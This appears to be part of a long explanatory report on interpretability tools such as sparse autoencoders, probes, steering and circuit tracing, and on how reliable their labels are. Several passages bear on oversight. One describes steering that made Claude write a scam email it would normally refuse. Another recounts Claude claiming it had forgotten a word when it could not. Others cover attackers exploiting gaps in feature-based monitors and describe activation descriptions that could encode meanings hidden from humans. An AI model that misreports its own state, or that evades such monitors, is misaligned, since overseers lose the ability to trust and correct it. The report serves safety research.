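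The team deliberately chose a simple encoder. More powerful algorithms can find sparse descriptions more accurately, but they might recover concepts that are present in the activations but that the language model itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder is similar to an ordinary MLP layer, so it should be able to extract roughly what the model can.

The results for this model were promising, but it was far simpler than any commercial system. Bricken and colleagues also analysed the model's features partly by tracing their direct effect on the next word, which is much harder in a model with many layers.

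### From 4,096 features to 34 million

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They studied the residual stream at the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also collects the output of all earlier layers, so concepts that several layers compute together should be easier to find there.

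They trained three SAEs:

| Features in the dictionary | Inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% | About 1 million |
| About 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| About 34 million | 65% | About 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many features as the second-largest, but only about four times as many were ever active in the sample. For all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals.

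Larger dictionaries contained more specific features. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Larger dictionaries also had features for rarer concepts, including a group of earthquake features with no equivalent in the smallest. For single-word concepts such as foods and chemical elements, a dictionary with N active features had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared roughly once in every N tokens. By this rule, the largest dictionary would be likely to miss concepts much rarer than one in 12 million tokens, and a dictionary would need about a billion active features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

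A dangerous concept may be rare in the text used to train the SAE, so the SAE may have no single feature for it. The information may still be captured, because several broader features might describe the concept together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". But an engineer who searches for a single feature for the concept would not find one.

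Even the features in the dictionary are hard to survey. Reading about the 12 million active ones for one minute each would take 23 years without a break. Researchers use language models to write labels. To find features for a concept, they usually give Claude text about it, see which features are active, and exclude those that are also active on unrelated text. This search has some of the same limitations as a probe, because someone has to decide what to look for.

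### The Golden Gate Bridge and other features

The study's best-known feature was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. It was also active for photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. It was less active for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

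To see whether the feature affected the model, Templeton and colleagues held it at ten times its highest normal value. When they asked Claude about itself, it said it was the bridge. They had named the feature by looking only at what activated it, so this result tested the name. However, the experiment does not show what the feature does at normal levels.

Templeton and colleagues narrowed down the description of another feature by testing it on different inputs. It was active for the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program, so it might have been a detector for typing errors. But it was also active for similar mistakes in two other programming languages and for attempts to divide by zero, and it was not active for the same misspelling in English prose. They concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code. Raising its activation made Claude report an error in a correct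 program, and setting it to a strongly negative value made Claude predict the output of a faulty program as if the fault were absent.

The most active features were often not the most important. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. They switched off each active feature in turn to see how much the answer, Sacramento, depended on it. The five features that mattered most were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These are plausible steps towards the answer. However, the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. The team acknowledges that it picked a favourable example, and for some other prompts the features revealed no interesting steps.

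### Features related to safety

Templeton and colleagues also found features for unsafe code, hidden backdoors, racist slurs, excessive praise, secrecy, scam emails and biological weapons. Raising several of these changed what Claude did. Setting the unsafe-code feature to five times its maximum made Claude write a program with a memory error that attackers could exploit. Setting the scam-email feature to ten times its maximum made it write a fraudulent email, which it would normally have refused to do.

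One experiment showed the advantage of not choosing concepts beforehand. Claude was asked to forget a word and said it had, though its design makes this impossible. A feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the team increased this feature's activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. The researchers say they might not have predicted this feature's involvement, so they would have been unlikely to train a probe for it.

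The team also built simple probes from the few examples it had used to find certain features. The researchers could not tell what the probe directions represented by reading the passages that activated them, and in most cases the directions did not steer Claude as expected. As the team acknowledges, the test used very few examples, and probes may do better with more.

Finding a feature for deception does not show that a model deceives people. The feature could be active because the model is reading a novel about a liar or explaining what fraud is. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and they say their study does not show that any of the features are useful for safety. Before using such a feature as a warning, an engineer would need to measure how often it gives false alarms and how often it misses deception.

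### What the study's own authors could not establish

The team's most basic difficulty was measuring success. Training minimises reconstruction error and total activation, but the researchers wanted features that explain the model, and no formula measures how well features do that. Using more computing power lowered the loss predictably, but the team didn't know how closely the features matched Claude's own concepts.

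Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found less than a tenth of the features in the one layer they studied, and possibly far less. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with these methods would take much more computing power than training Claude itself.

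The SAEs were also not trained on conversations in the format that Claude uses with people. They were applied to the middle of the model, where concepts computed partly in later layers would be incomplete. The success with photographs suggests that features can remain meaningful on unfamiliar inputs, and the team cites this as a reason for optimism about using them in a safety case. But the team also says that a safety case would require knowing that the analysis holds outside the training data, and a few successful examples cannot establish that.

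The study therefore supports the first half of Bloomfield and Rushby's footnote, that researchers can link learned concepts to patterns of activity in a commercial model. It also largely agrees with the second half.

### Public dictionaries

Few outsiders could build on the Sonnet work directly, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. Training SAEs for a whole model also takes a lot of compute. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Gemma Scope* by publishing JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. The SAEs cover every layer of two of the models and selected layers of a larger one.

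*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Both collections include transcoders, and the newer one adds models that follow features across several layers. The newer collection also includes versions for models that Google trained to hold conversations, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Its SAEs use Matryoshka training, which, according to Google DeepMind's web page *Gemma Scope*, helps them find more useful concepts.

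In 2026, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) did something similar for seven models in the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba. For six of the seven, the SAEs use the base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides SAEs for instruction-following versions of Qwen3 and compares the public collections:

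| Collection | Models | Parts of the model covered | Text used to train the SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Private |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Private |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | Private |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Instruction-following Qwen3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |

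These collections let independent researchers repeat experiments and challenge labels, which an assessor would want before relying on the labels. For the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model, each of the 64 layers has a dictionary of about 82,000 features, so there are more than 5 million features to check. *Qwen-Scope* provides two versions of each dictionary.

An assessor also needs a dictionary for the exact model in use. SAEs for a base model may miss concepts that emerge when the developer trains it to follow instructions, which is often when a model learns how to respond to dangerous requests. None of the five collections covers a closed commercial model such as Claude or GPT.

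Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that researchers will use Gemma Scope 2 to audit AI agents and speed up work on problems such as jailbreaks and false answers. Its interpretability team is more cautious about the method, and said in the release announcement that it had made fundamental research on tools such as SAEs a lower priority. The release of a large collection is therefore not evidence that the team expects bigger dictionaries to solve the remaining problems.

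### Describing activations in sentences

An SAE outputs a list of active features, which may have hundreds of entries for a single token. Someone still has to work out what the combination means. Newer methods use a language model to describe an activation vector directly in ordinary sentences. Barez and colleagues treat these methods as a separate branch of interpretability from SAEs.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activation vectors. A researcher copies a vector from the model under study into the oracle, where a token would normally go, and asks a question such as "What is this model trying to do?" Developers train the oracle on vectors for which they already know the answer, perhaps because they know what text produced them. Unlike a probe, the same oracle can answer questions about many concepts, including some its developers did not anticipate.

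A natural language autoencoder works more like an SAE, but with a passage of text in place of the list of features. One language model writes a description of the activation vector, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt vector more accurate, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions, and a description that omits something important should lead to a larger error. Neuronpedia is a public website for exploring the insides of language models, and its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) now lists natural language autoencoders among the site's new tools.

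Sentences can express relationships that a list of features leaves out. For example, features for "user", "lie" and "password" might all be active whether the user is lying about a password or the model is planning to lie about one, and a sentence could distinguish the two cases. But the sentence could also be wrong, and a false description may be as convincing as a true one because language models write fluently whether or not they have good evidence.

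Each method has its own source of error. An oracle may answer partly from general knowledge, for example by inferring from a medical topic that the model is being careful. In a natural language autoencoder, the two models could learn to use certain words as a code that helps reconstruction but means something different to a human reader. Reconstruction error could then be low even if the text's plain meaning were false, because the text would still contain the right information.

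Researchers can test these methods by training a model to keep a secret and checking whether the description reveals it. Success would be useful evidence, though a planted secret may be easier to detect than one that arises in ordinary training. Assessors should treat a fluent description as a hypothesis about the model and check it by other means.

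## Are the concepts found real, and are their labels accurate?

An SAE will produce features for any set of activation vectors, and a language model will write a label for any feature, so neither the feature nor its label shows that the network under study has the concept. Researchers have therefore devised tests that a spurious feature or an inaccurate label should fail. Most recent tests are for SAEs, though several problems they reveal also affect neurons and probes.

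### Does a second training run find the same features?

An SAE starts training with random weights set by a number called the random seed. If an SAE recovers concepts that the network really has, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using SAEs that were trained on the same activation vectors in the same order and differed only in their seeds.

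To compare two SAEs, they matched their features one-to-one, choosing the pairs with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold is fairly lenient, because directions 45 degrees apart still pass. But features rarely pass by chance, because two random directions in a layer with hundreds of neurons are almost at right angles.

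Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger SAEs and increased with longer training.

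Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. An engineer who had trained only the second SAE would probably have found no single feature for these citations.

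*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. In that test, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The test compared only decoder directions, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The unstable features had little effect on average. Removing them harmed the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Their share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8%. An ordinary ReLU SAE had almost no unstable features, but it accounted for only 83% of the variation in the activation vectors, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features.

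An assessor could train several SAEs and keep only the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way, and after brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activation vectors almost as well as ordinary dictionaries did. But discarding the unstable features is a safety risk, because a feature with little effect on average could still matter in a rare and dangerous case. A feature that recurs in every run could also reflect a bias that all the SAEs share.

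### Concepts that are not single directions

The unstable features differed from run to run, but as a group they occupied nearly the same region of the activation space each time. This could happen if a concept needs more than one dimension, as in the earlier example of weekdays arranged around a circle.

Suppose the days of the week are equally spaced around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees. An SAE can rebuild every day exactly from three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, by mixing the two nearest to each day. A second SAE can do the same with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, with almost the same sparsity penalty. In the first SAE, the 120-degree feature is most active for Wednesday and Thursday, so someone might label it "midweek". In the second, the 180-degree feature is most active for Thursday and Friday. No feature in one SAE has a similarity above 0.5 with any feature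 in the other, so under the 0.7 rule they have no features in common, even though both describe the same circle.

Language models do seem to contain such circles. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year. Engels and colleagues also found evidence that models use these circles to calculate, for example, which day falls two days after Monday.

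In 2026, a team that included researchers from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, connected this geometry to the problem of random seeds. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, that team argues that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of SAE features, so we should expect different seeds to give different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features. They gave 80 features independent directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So shared planes can cause instability, but they may not cause all of it in real models.

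A label such as "midweek" may therefore correctly describe when a feature is active but misrepresent how the network stores the concept. Researchers have to examine groups of features together to find the circle. The standard practice of labelling each feature separately makes this harder.

### Is there one correct set of features?

Even when every concept has its own direction, researchers may disagree about what counts as one concept. San Francisco, for example, had one feature in the smallest Claude dictionary and eleven in the largest. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete list of concepts that cannot be divided further.

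To test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a complete set of features, researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some nearly duplicated features the smaller SAE already had, but others improved its reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing information. To test whether features were indivisible, the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. Many features broke down into combinations of others, such as a feature for Einstein that split into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

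Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should either look for better methods or choose a dictionary size that suits the task. A small dictionary might be enough to check whether a model recognises medical questions, while checking for one particular drug might require a larger one. Choosing a size this way is reasonable for an engineer who knows what to look for, but it is less helpful for one who wants to inspect every concept, because the number of concepts depends on the dictionary.

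### Would a random network pass the same tests?

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good test of learned concepts should give it a low score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. As a control, they also replaced each token's usual list of numbers in the trained models with random noise, so that the same token had different numbers each time it appeared.

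For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 features. It then judged, from the label alone, whether the tokens marked in a passage activated the feature. In many settings, trained and randomised models scored similarly, while the noise control scored close to chance. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as model size increased.

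A random network can pass because a token such as "dog" starts as the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, and the fixed random weights transform it consistently enough for an SAE to find a direction for it. The label "the word dog" is then accurate, but it describes a pattern in the text that the network did not have to learn.

Features in randomised models were simpler, and were usually active for only one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Repeating the training with new seeds also distinguishes trained models from randomised ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features collapsed in a random version of GPT-2, although its features could still get high labelling scores. Researchers who report a labelling score should therefore also report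 the score for a random network.

### Exceptions that the label does not mention

A feature can recur in every run and depend on what the network has learned, yet fail to activate in cases its label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known.

One feature in a Gemma Scope SAE appeared to detect words that begin with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. But the feature was inactive for the word "short", even though the model could spell it. A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction.

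When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to name S as the first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from that feature's direction, switching it off made little difference. The narrow "short" feature was representing the first letter in place of the general "starts with S" feature, which they call absorption.

The cause is the sparsity penalty, which rises with total activation. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and the rest of the meaning of "short" is (0, 1), so the token "short" produces the vector (1, 1). Two features with these directions can rebuild the vector with activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild it just as accurately with an activation of 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training favours the single feature and leaves "starts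 with S" inactive.

Chanin and colleagues checked this explanation on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. In real language models, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not remove it. Researchers designed Matryoshka SAEs partly to reduce absorption.

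A general feature can also split into narrower features that together cover the same concept. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lower-case l. Researchers detect such splits by checking whether adding a second feature noticeably improves a small probe. *Tree SAE* (2026), for instance, counts an increase in F1 of more than 0.03 as a split.

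Absorption is more dangerous because the exceptions are hard to predict, and an attacker needs to find only one. A feature labelled "requests for toxic chemicals" might not activate for a chemical that has its own feature. If that chemical accounts for 1% of relevant requests, an engineer who tests 50 of them at random has about a 60% chance of missing it.

### Labels written from the strongest activations

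Researchers usually label a neuron or feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. These are often the clearest examples, but they may not be typical. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens in a collection of text (the numbers are invented):

| Activation | Tokens | Tokens about dogs | Share about dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 to 8 | 180 | 126 | 70% |
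| Below 4 | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| All active tokens | 1,000 | 346 | 35% |

Someone who reads the top 20 examples will confidently label the feature "dogs", although nearly two-thirds of the tokens that activate it have nothing to do with dogs. The label might still be useful to an engineer who counts only activations above 8, but it would be badly wrong if the engineer treated any activation as a sign of dogs.

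The label a neuron gets can depend on which sentences researchers use to test it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For some neurons, the sentences that activated them most strongly in one collection seemed to share a simple theme, but those in another collection suggested a different one. Combinations of neurons had the same problem. This happens partly because any one collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so the study recommends using several.

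Testing a label on random text can fail to show that it is incomplete. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but is active on only about one token in 10,000. The feature has a 90% chance of never being active in a random sample of 1,000 tokens. A label that mentions only Socrates would then pass, because nothing in the sample could contradict it.

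An average score can also hide poor labels on the features that contribute most to an SAE's activity. Zhang and Wang found that in SAEs with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active ones typically contributed 7.8% of the total activation for each input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. Across hundreds of SAEs, the features that contributed most were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. If 95% of features have good labels but the other 5% account for most of the activation, a score that counts every feature equally gives too favourable a picture.

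In most large projects, one language model writes the labels and another grades them, with no correct answers to check against. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people find out why a label fails. The labelling model may miss a pattern in spelling, such as a shared word ending, or in context, such as the tone of a passage. In other cases no label could be accurate, because the feature is active for unrelated things or because two features split one concept arbitrarily.

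One tool compares the labels from three language models, along with three kinds of score, and directs a person to the cases most worth checking. It was tried on 16,384 features with three experts. Agreement between models helps people decide what to inspect, but it is weaker evidence that a label is correct, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

### Do SAE features detect concepts better than a simple probe?

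If an SAE feature closely matches a concept, it should detect that concept well. In the first-letter experiments, however, Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE's features performed as well as ordinary logistic regression probes.

Researchers then tried harder tasks, where SAEs might do better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares probes that use SAE features with standard methods on more than 100 datasets, including cases with few training examples, classes of very unequal size, incorrect labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes outperformed the standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve the results.

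Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025 for the safety task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. Probes that used a few SAE features did noticeably worse on those unfamiliar prompts, and single features did worse still. These results contributed to the team's decision to make SAE research a lower priority.

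One likely reason is that a probe can use the whole activation vector, including information the SAE fails to reconstruct. The probe is also trained specifically to detect the concept, while the SAE's features have to represent everything in the text.

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. An SAE's strength is finding concepts that nobody was looking for, such as the inner-conflict feature in Claude. Once researchers know about a concept, they can collect examples and train a probe to detect it.

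This is a good argument for using SAEs early in an investigation, although *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also reports that simple methods could match SAEs at some tasks that resemble discovery, such as finding faults in datasets. Discovery is also difficult to measure because an engineer cannot count the concepts that an SAE has failed to reveal, whereas it is possible to estimate how many harmful prompts a probe misses.

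### What do the statistical guarantees cover?

Some researchers have tried to provide guarantees for labels. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) starts from methods such as Network Dissection, which compare a neuron with every concept on a list and choose the best match. How well a concept appears to match depends on which photographs the researcher used, so a concept could come out best by chance.

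Their first result limits the role of luck. If the match is measured by accuracy, the share of photographs on which the neuron and the concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured accuracy of every concept on the list is within this margin of its true value:

margin = √[ln(2 × number of concepts / δ) / (2 × number of photographs)]

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.023. The chosen concept's true accuracy is then at most 0.046 below that of the best concept on the list. Other measures of the match have wider margins, especially for rare concepts:

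| Measure of the match | Margin with 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.023 |
| Overlap score, if 500 photographs contain the concept or activate the neuron | 0.10 |
| AUROC, if 1 photograph in 10 contains the concept | 0.08 |
| AUROC, if 1 photograph in 1,000 contains the concept | 0.73 |

The last margin is useless because AUROC only runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy has a small margin even for rare concepts, but it can be a poor measure for them. For example, if a concept appears in one photograph in 1,000, a neuron that is never active has an accuracy of 99.9%.

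The guarantee applies on average to photographs drawn at random from the same source as the test collection. It does not cover photographs taken with a different camera or in unusual weather, or images that an attacker has altered. It also concerns only the concepts on the list, so the best-matching concept could still be a poor match. The mathematics also applies to directions and SAE features, but Yan and colleagues tested it only on simulated data and image networks.

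Their second result replaces the single label with a set of possible labels. They draw 100 random samples from the original photographs, allowing repeats, and relabel the neuron using each sample. They then add labels to the set, most frequent first, until it covers at least 95 of the 100 results. A neuron whose set contains only "dog" has a more stable label than one whose set contains "dog", "grass" and "ball".

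The probability that the set contains the right concept depends on how often a single run chooses the wrong one. For a set that accounts for exactly 95 results, the formula guarantees a probability of at least 99.7% if the error rate per run is 1%, but only 44% if it is 5%. The error rate depends on how much higher the right concept scores than the next-best one. When the score is accuracy and there are 1,000 concepts, keeping the error rate to 2% takes about 9,200 photographs if the gap is 5 percentage points, and about 230,000 if it is 1 point. The gap may be even smaller between concepts with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy", and in practice nobody knows its true size.

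The result also holds only if the right concept is on the list. The formula treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same photographs. If the original collection shows dogs only on grass, every collection drawn from it will too, and all 100 runs may make the same mistake. The set is therefore better evidence that a label is stable than that it is correct.

A researcher who checks thousands of features for a connection with, say, positive film reviews will find some connections by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls these false discoveries with knockoffs, which are artificial decoys. Each decoy has roughly the same correlations with the other features as the original feature does, but contains no extra information about the reviews.

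Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features from an SAE for Pythia 70M and used 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He trained one classifier on the features and their decoys together to predict whether each sentence was positive or negative, then compared each feature's weight with its decoy's. A feature unrelated to the answer should have a larger weight than its decoy about as often as a smaller one. The number of decoys that outweigh their features by a large margin therefore estimates how many unrelated features outweigh their decoys by that margin.

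Enkhbayar selected 129 features, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. If the method's assumptions hold, the share of false discoveries will average no more than 10% over many repetitions of the experiment. For 129 features, 10% would be about 13 mistakes. The share in any one experiment may be higher, so the method does not guarantee that at most 10% of the 129 are false, although Enkhbayar suggests that researchers could report this.

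The assumptions are also doubtful here, because the decoys are based on a normal distribution (a bell curve), whereas SAE features are never negative and most are usually zero. A feature that carries relevant signal can still fail the test if that signal is weak or if another feature carries the same information, so the results do not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the 383 features that failed carry none. He also tested only the most active features, which left out 98% of the dictionary, including most of the rare features that could matter for safety.

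Even if the assumptions were correct, the guarantee would cover only a statistical connection between features and the sentiment of sentences like those in the sample. Enkhbayar's method does not check what any feature means, so a feature could pass its test and still have the wrong label.

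## How is it shown that a concept affects what the network does?

A feature can recur in every training run, have an accurate label and still make no difference to the network's output. Researchers test whether a feature affects the output by intervening on the network's activations, mainly in three ways. Ablation removes a concept, steering adds one, and activation patching copies activations from one forward pass into another.

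### Ablation

To ablate a neuron, a researcher fixes its activation at a neutral value and lets the later layers run as usual. Researchers often use the neuron's average activation rather than zero. If a neuron's output is normally between 4 and 6, setting it to zero could disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to the concept.

To ablate a direction d of length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation vector a that lies along it:

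ablated a = a − (a · d)d

This is how the earlier example removed "dog" from a photograph's activation vector.

Ablation supports a causal claim if the output that should depend on the concept changes and other outputs do not. If removing the "dog" direction also stops the network from recognising buses, the researcher may have damaged the network more broadly. As a control, the researcher can remove a random direction of similar strength, which should have much less effect. If removing the concept's direction changes nothing, the network probably doesn't need it for that input, although another part of the network may have compensated.

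### Steering

To steer a network, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

steered a = a + αd

The constant α sets the strength. A causal claim gains support if, at strengths that occur in ordinary use, the output moves towards the concept and otherwise stays sensible. It loses support if nothing changes at those strengths, or if raising α produces only gibberish.

Even a clearly successful test shows only that later layers respond to the direction. The network may never produce that signal itself, or may produce it only on inputs where it doesn't affect the output.

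### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a question about Dallas and the same question about Oakland. The researcher runs the network on both and records the activations. The researcher then runs the Dallas question again, but replaces the activation vector at one layer and token position with the one from the Oakland run.

If the answer changes from a fact about Texas to one about California, the copied vector carried information that determines the answer. Repeating the copying at every layer and position shows where that information is at each stage. For example, copying the vector at the city's name in layer 10 might change the answer, but copying it in layer 30 might not, because by then attention has moved the information to a later token.

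A whole vector carries many concepts at once, so researchers often copy only the part along one direction. If b is the vector from the other run, the patched vector is:

patched a = a + (b · d − a · d)d

In the four-neuron example, the dog facing the camera had the vector (2.0, 1.0, 0.4, 1.4) and a "dog" score of 2.0, while the cat had a score of 0.6. Patching the cat's score into the dog's run subtracts 1.4 × d from the dog's vector, which gives (1.3, 0.3, 1.1, 0.7). If the network now stops answering "dog", the direction explains at least part of why its answers to the two photographs differ. If the answer stays the same, the network must be distinguishing the photographs in some other way, at least for this pair.

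### Detecting a concept and controlling it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether directions that detect a concept well can also steer a model towards it. The tests covered two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, and the 500 concepts for each layer came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. A language model wrote training examples for each concept, and every method that needed labelled data learned from the same 144 examples.

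The detection test included some deliberately difficult negative examples, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense. In the steering test, the model responded to ordinary instructions while a researcher's method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then marked each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three qualities: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which a low mark reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but marks of 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

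| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

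The linear probe was among the best detectors but was worse at steering than the SAE features. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features made them much better detectors but slightly worse at steering. As with the earlier probes for false statements, accurate detection did not guarantee control over the output.

High detection scores on the synthetic examples are also weak evidence about how the model represents a concept. A classifier that only counted words, without access to the model's activations, scored 0.914, so the examples evidently contained telltale vocabulary.

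Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, and its lead was larger on the larger model. With every method that altered activations, stronger steering made the model follow its instructions less well.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results are partly due to poor automatic labels. In what they call a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026, *Steering LLMs?*) selected and labelled features with a supervised method, and SAEs then came close to LoRA's steering score. This suggests that the dictionaries contained better steering directions than their labels indicated, though finding them required the kind of supervision that SAEs were meant to avoid.

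AxBench measures whether a method is useful, not whether it describes the model correctly. Prompting ranked first even though it reveals nothing about the model's internals, and a direction the model does use may steer badly if it is only one of several that must change together.

### Tracing the steps to an answer

Researchers need a proposed mechanism before they can test it with an intervention. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to generate such proposals in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using a variant of the transcoders mentioned earlier.

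Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all of a model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They then replace the original MLP neurons with these features and keep the original attention, which produces a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

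A substitute that disagrees half the time is unreliable for explaining any particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they subtract the features' output from the original MLP block's output and add the difference back as an error term. If one entry of the MLP output should be 5.0 and the features add up to 4.2, the error term is 0.8. They also fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, at the values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms guarantee it whatever the features do.

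The next step is to draw an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each arrow's strength is the source's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the target. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3.0 from "Dallas", 0.8 from "state" and 0.7 from error terms. The total is 4.5, of which about 16% is unexplained. That part can't be traced further back, because error terms have no incoming arrows.

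A graph can contain millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the parts with little influence on the output. Typically, a tenth of the nodes remain and the graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

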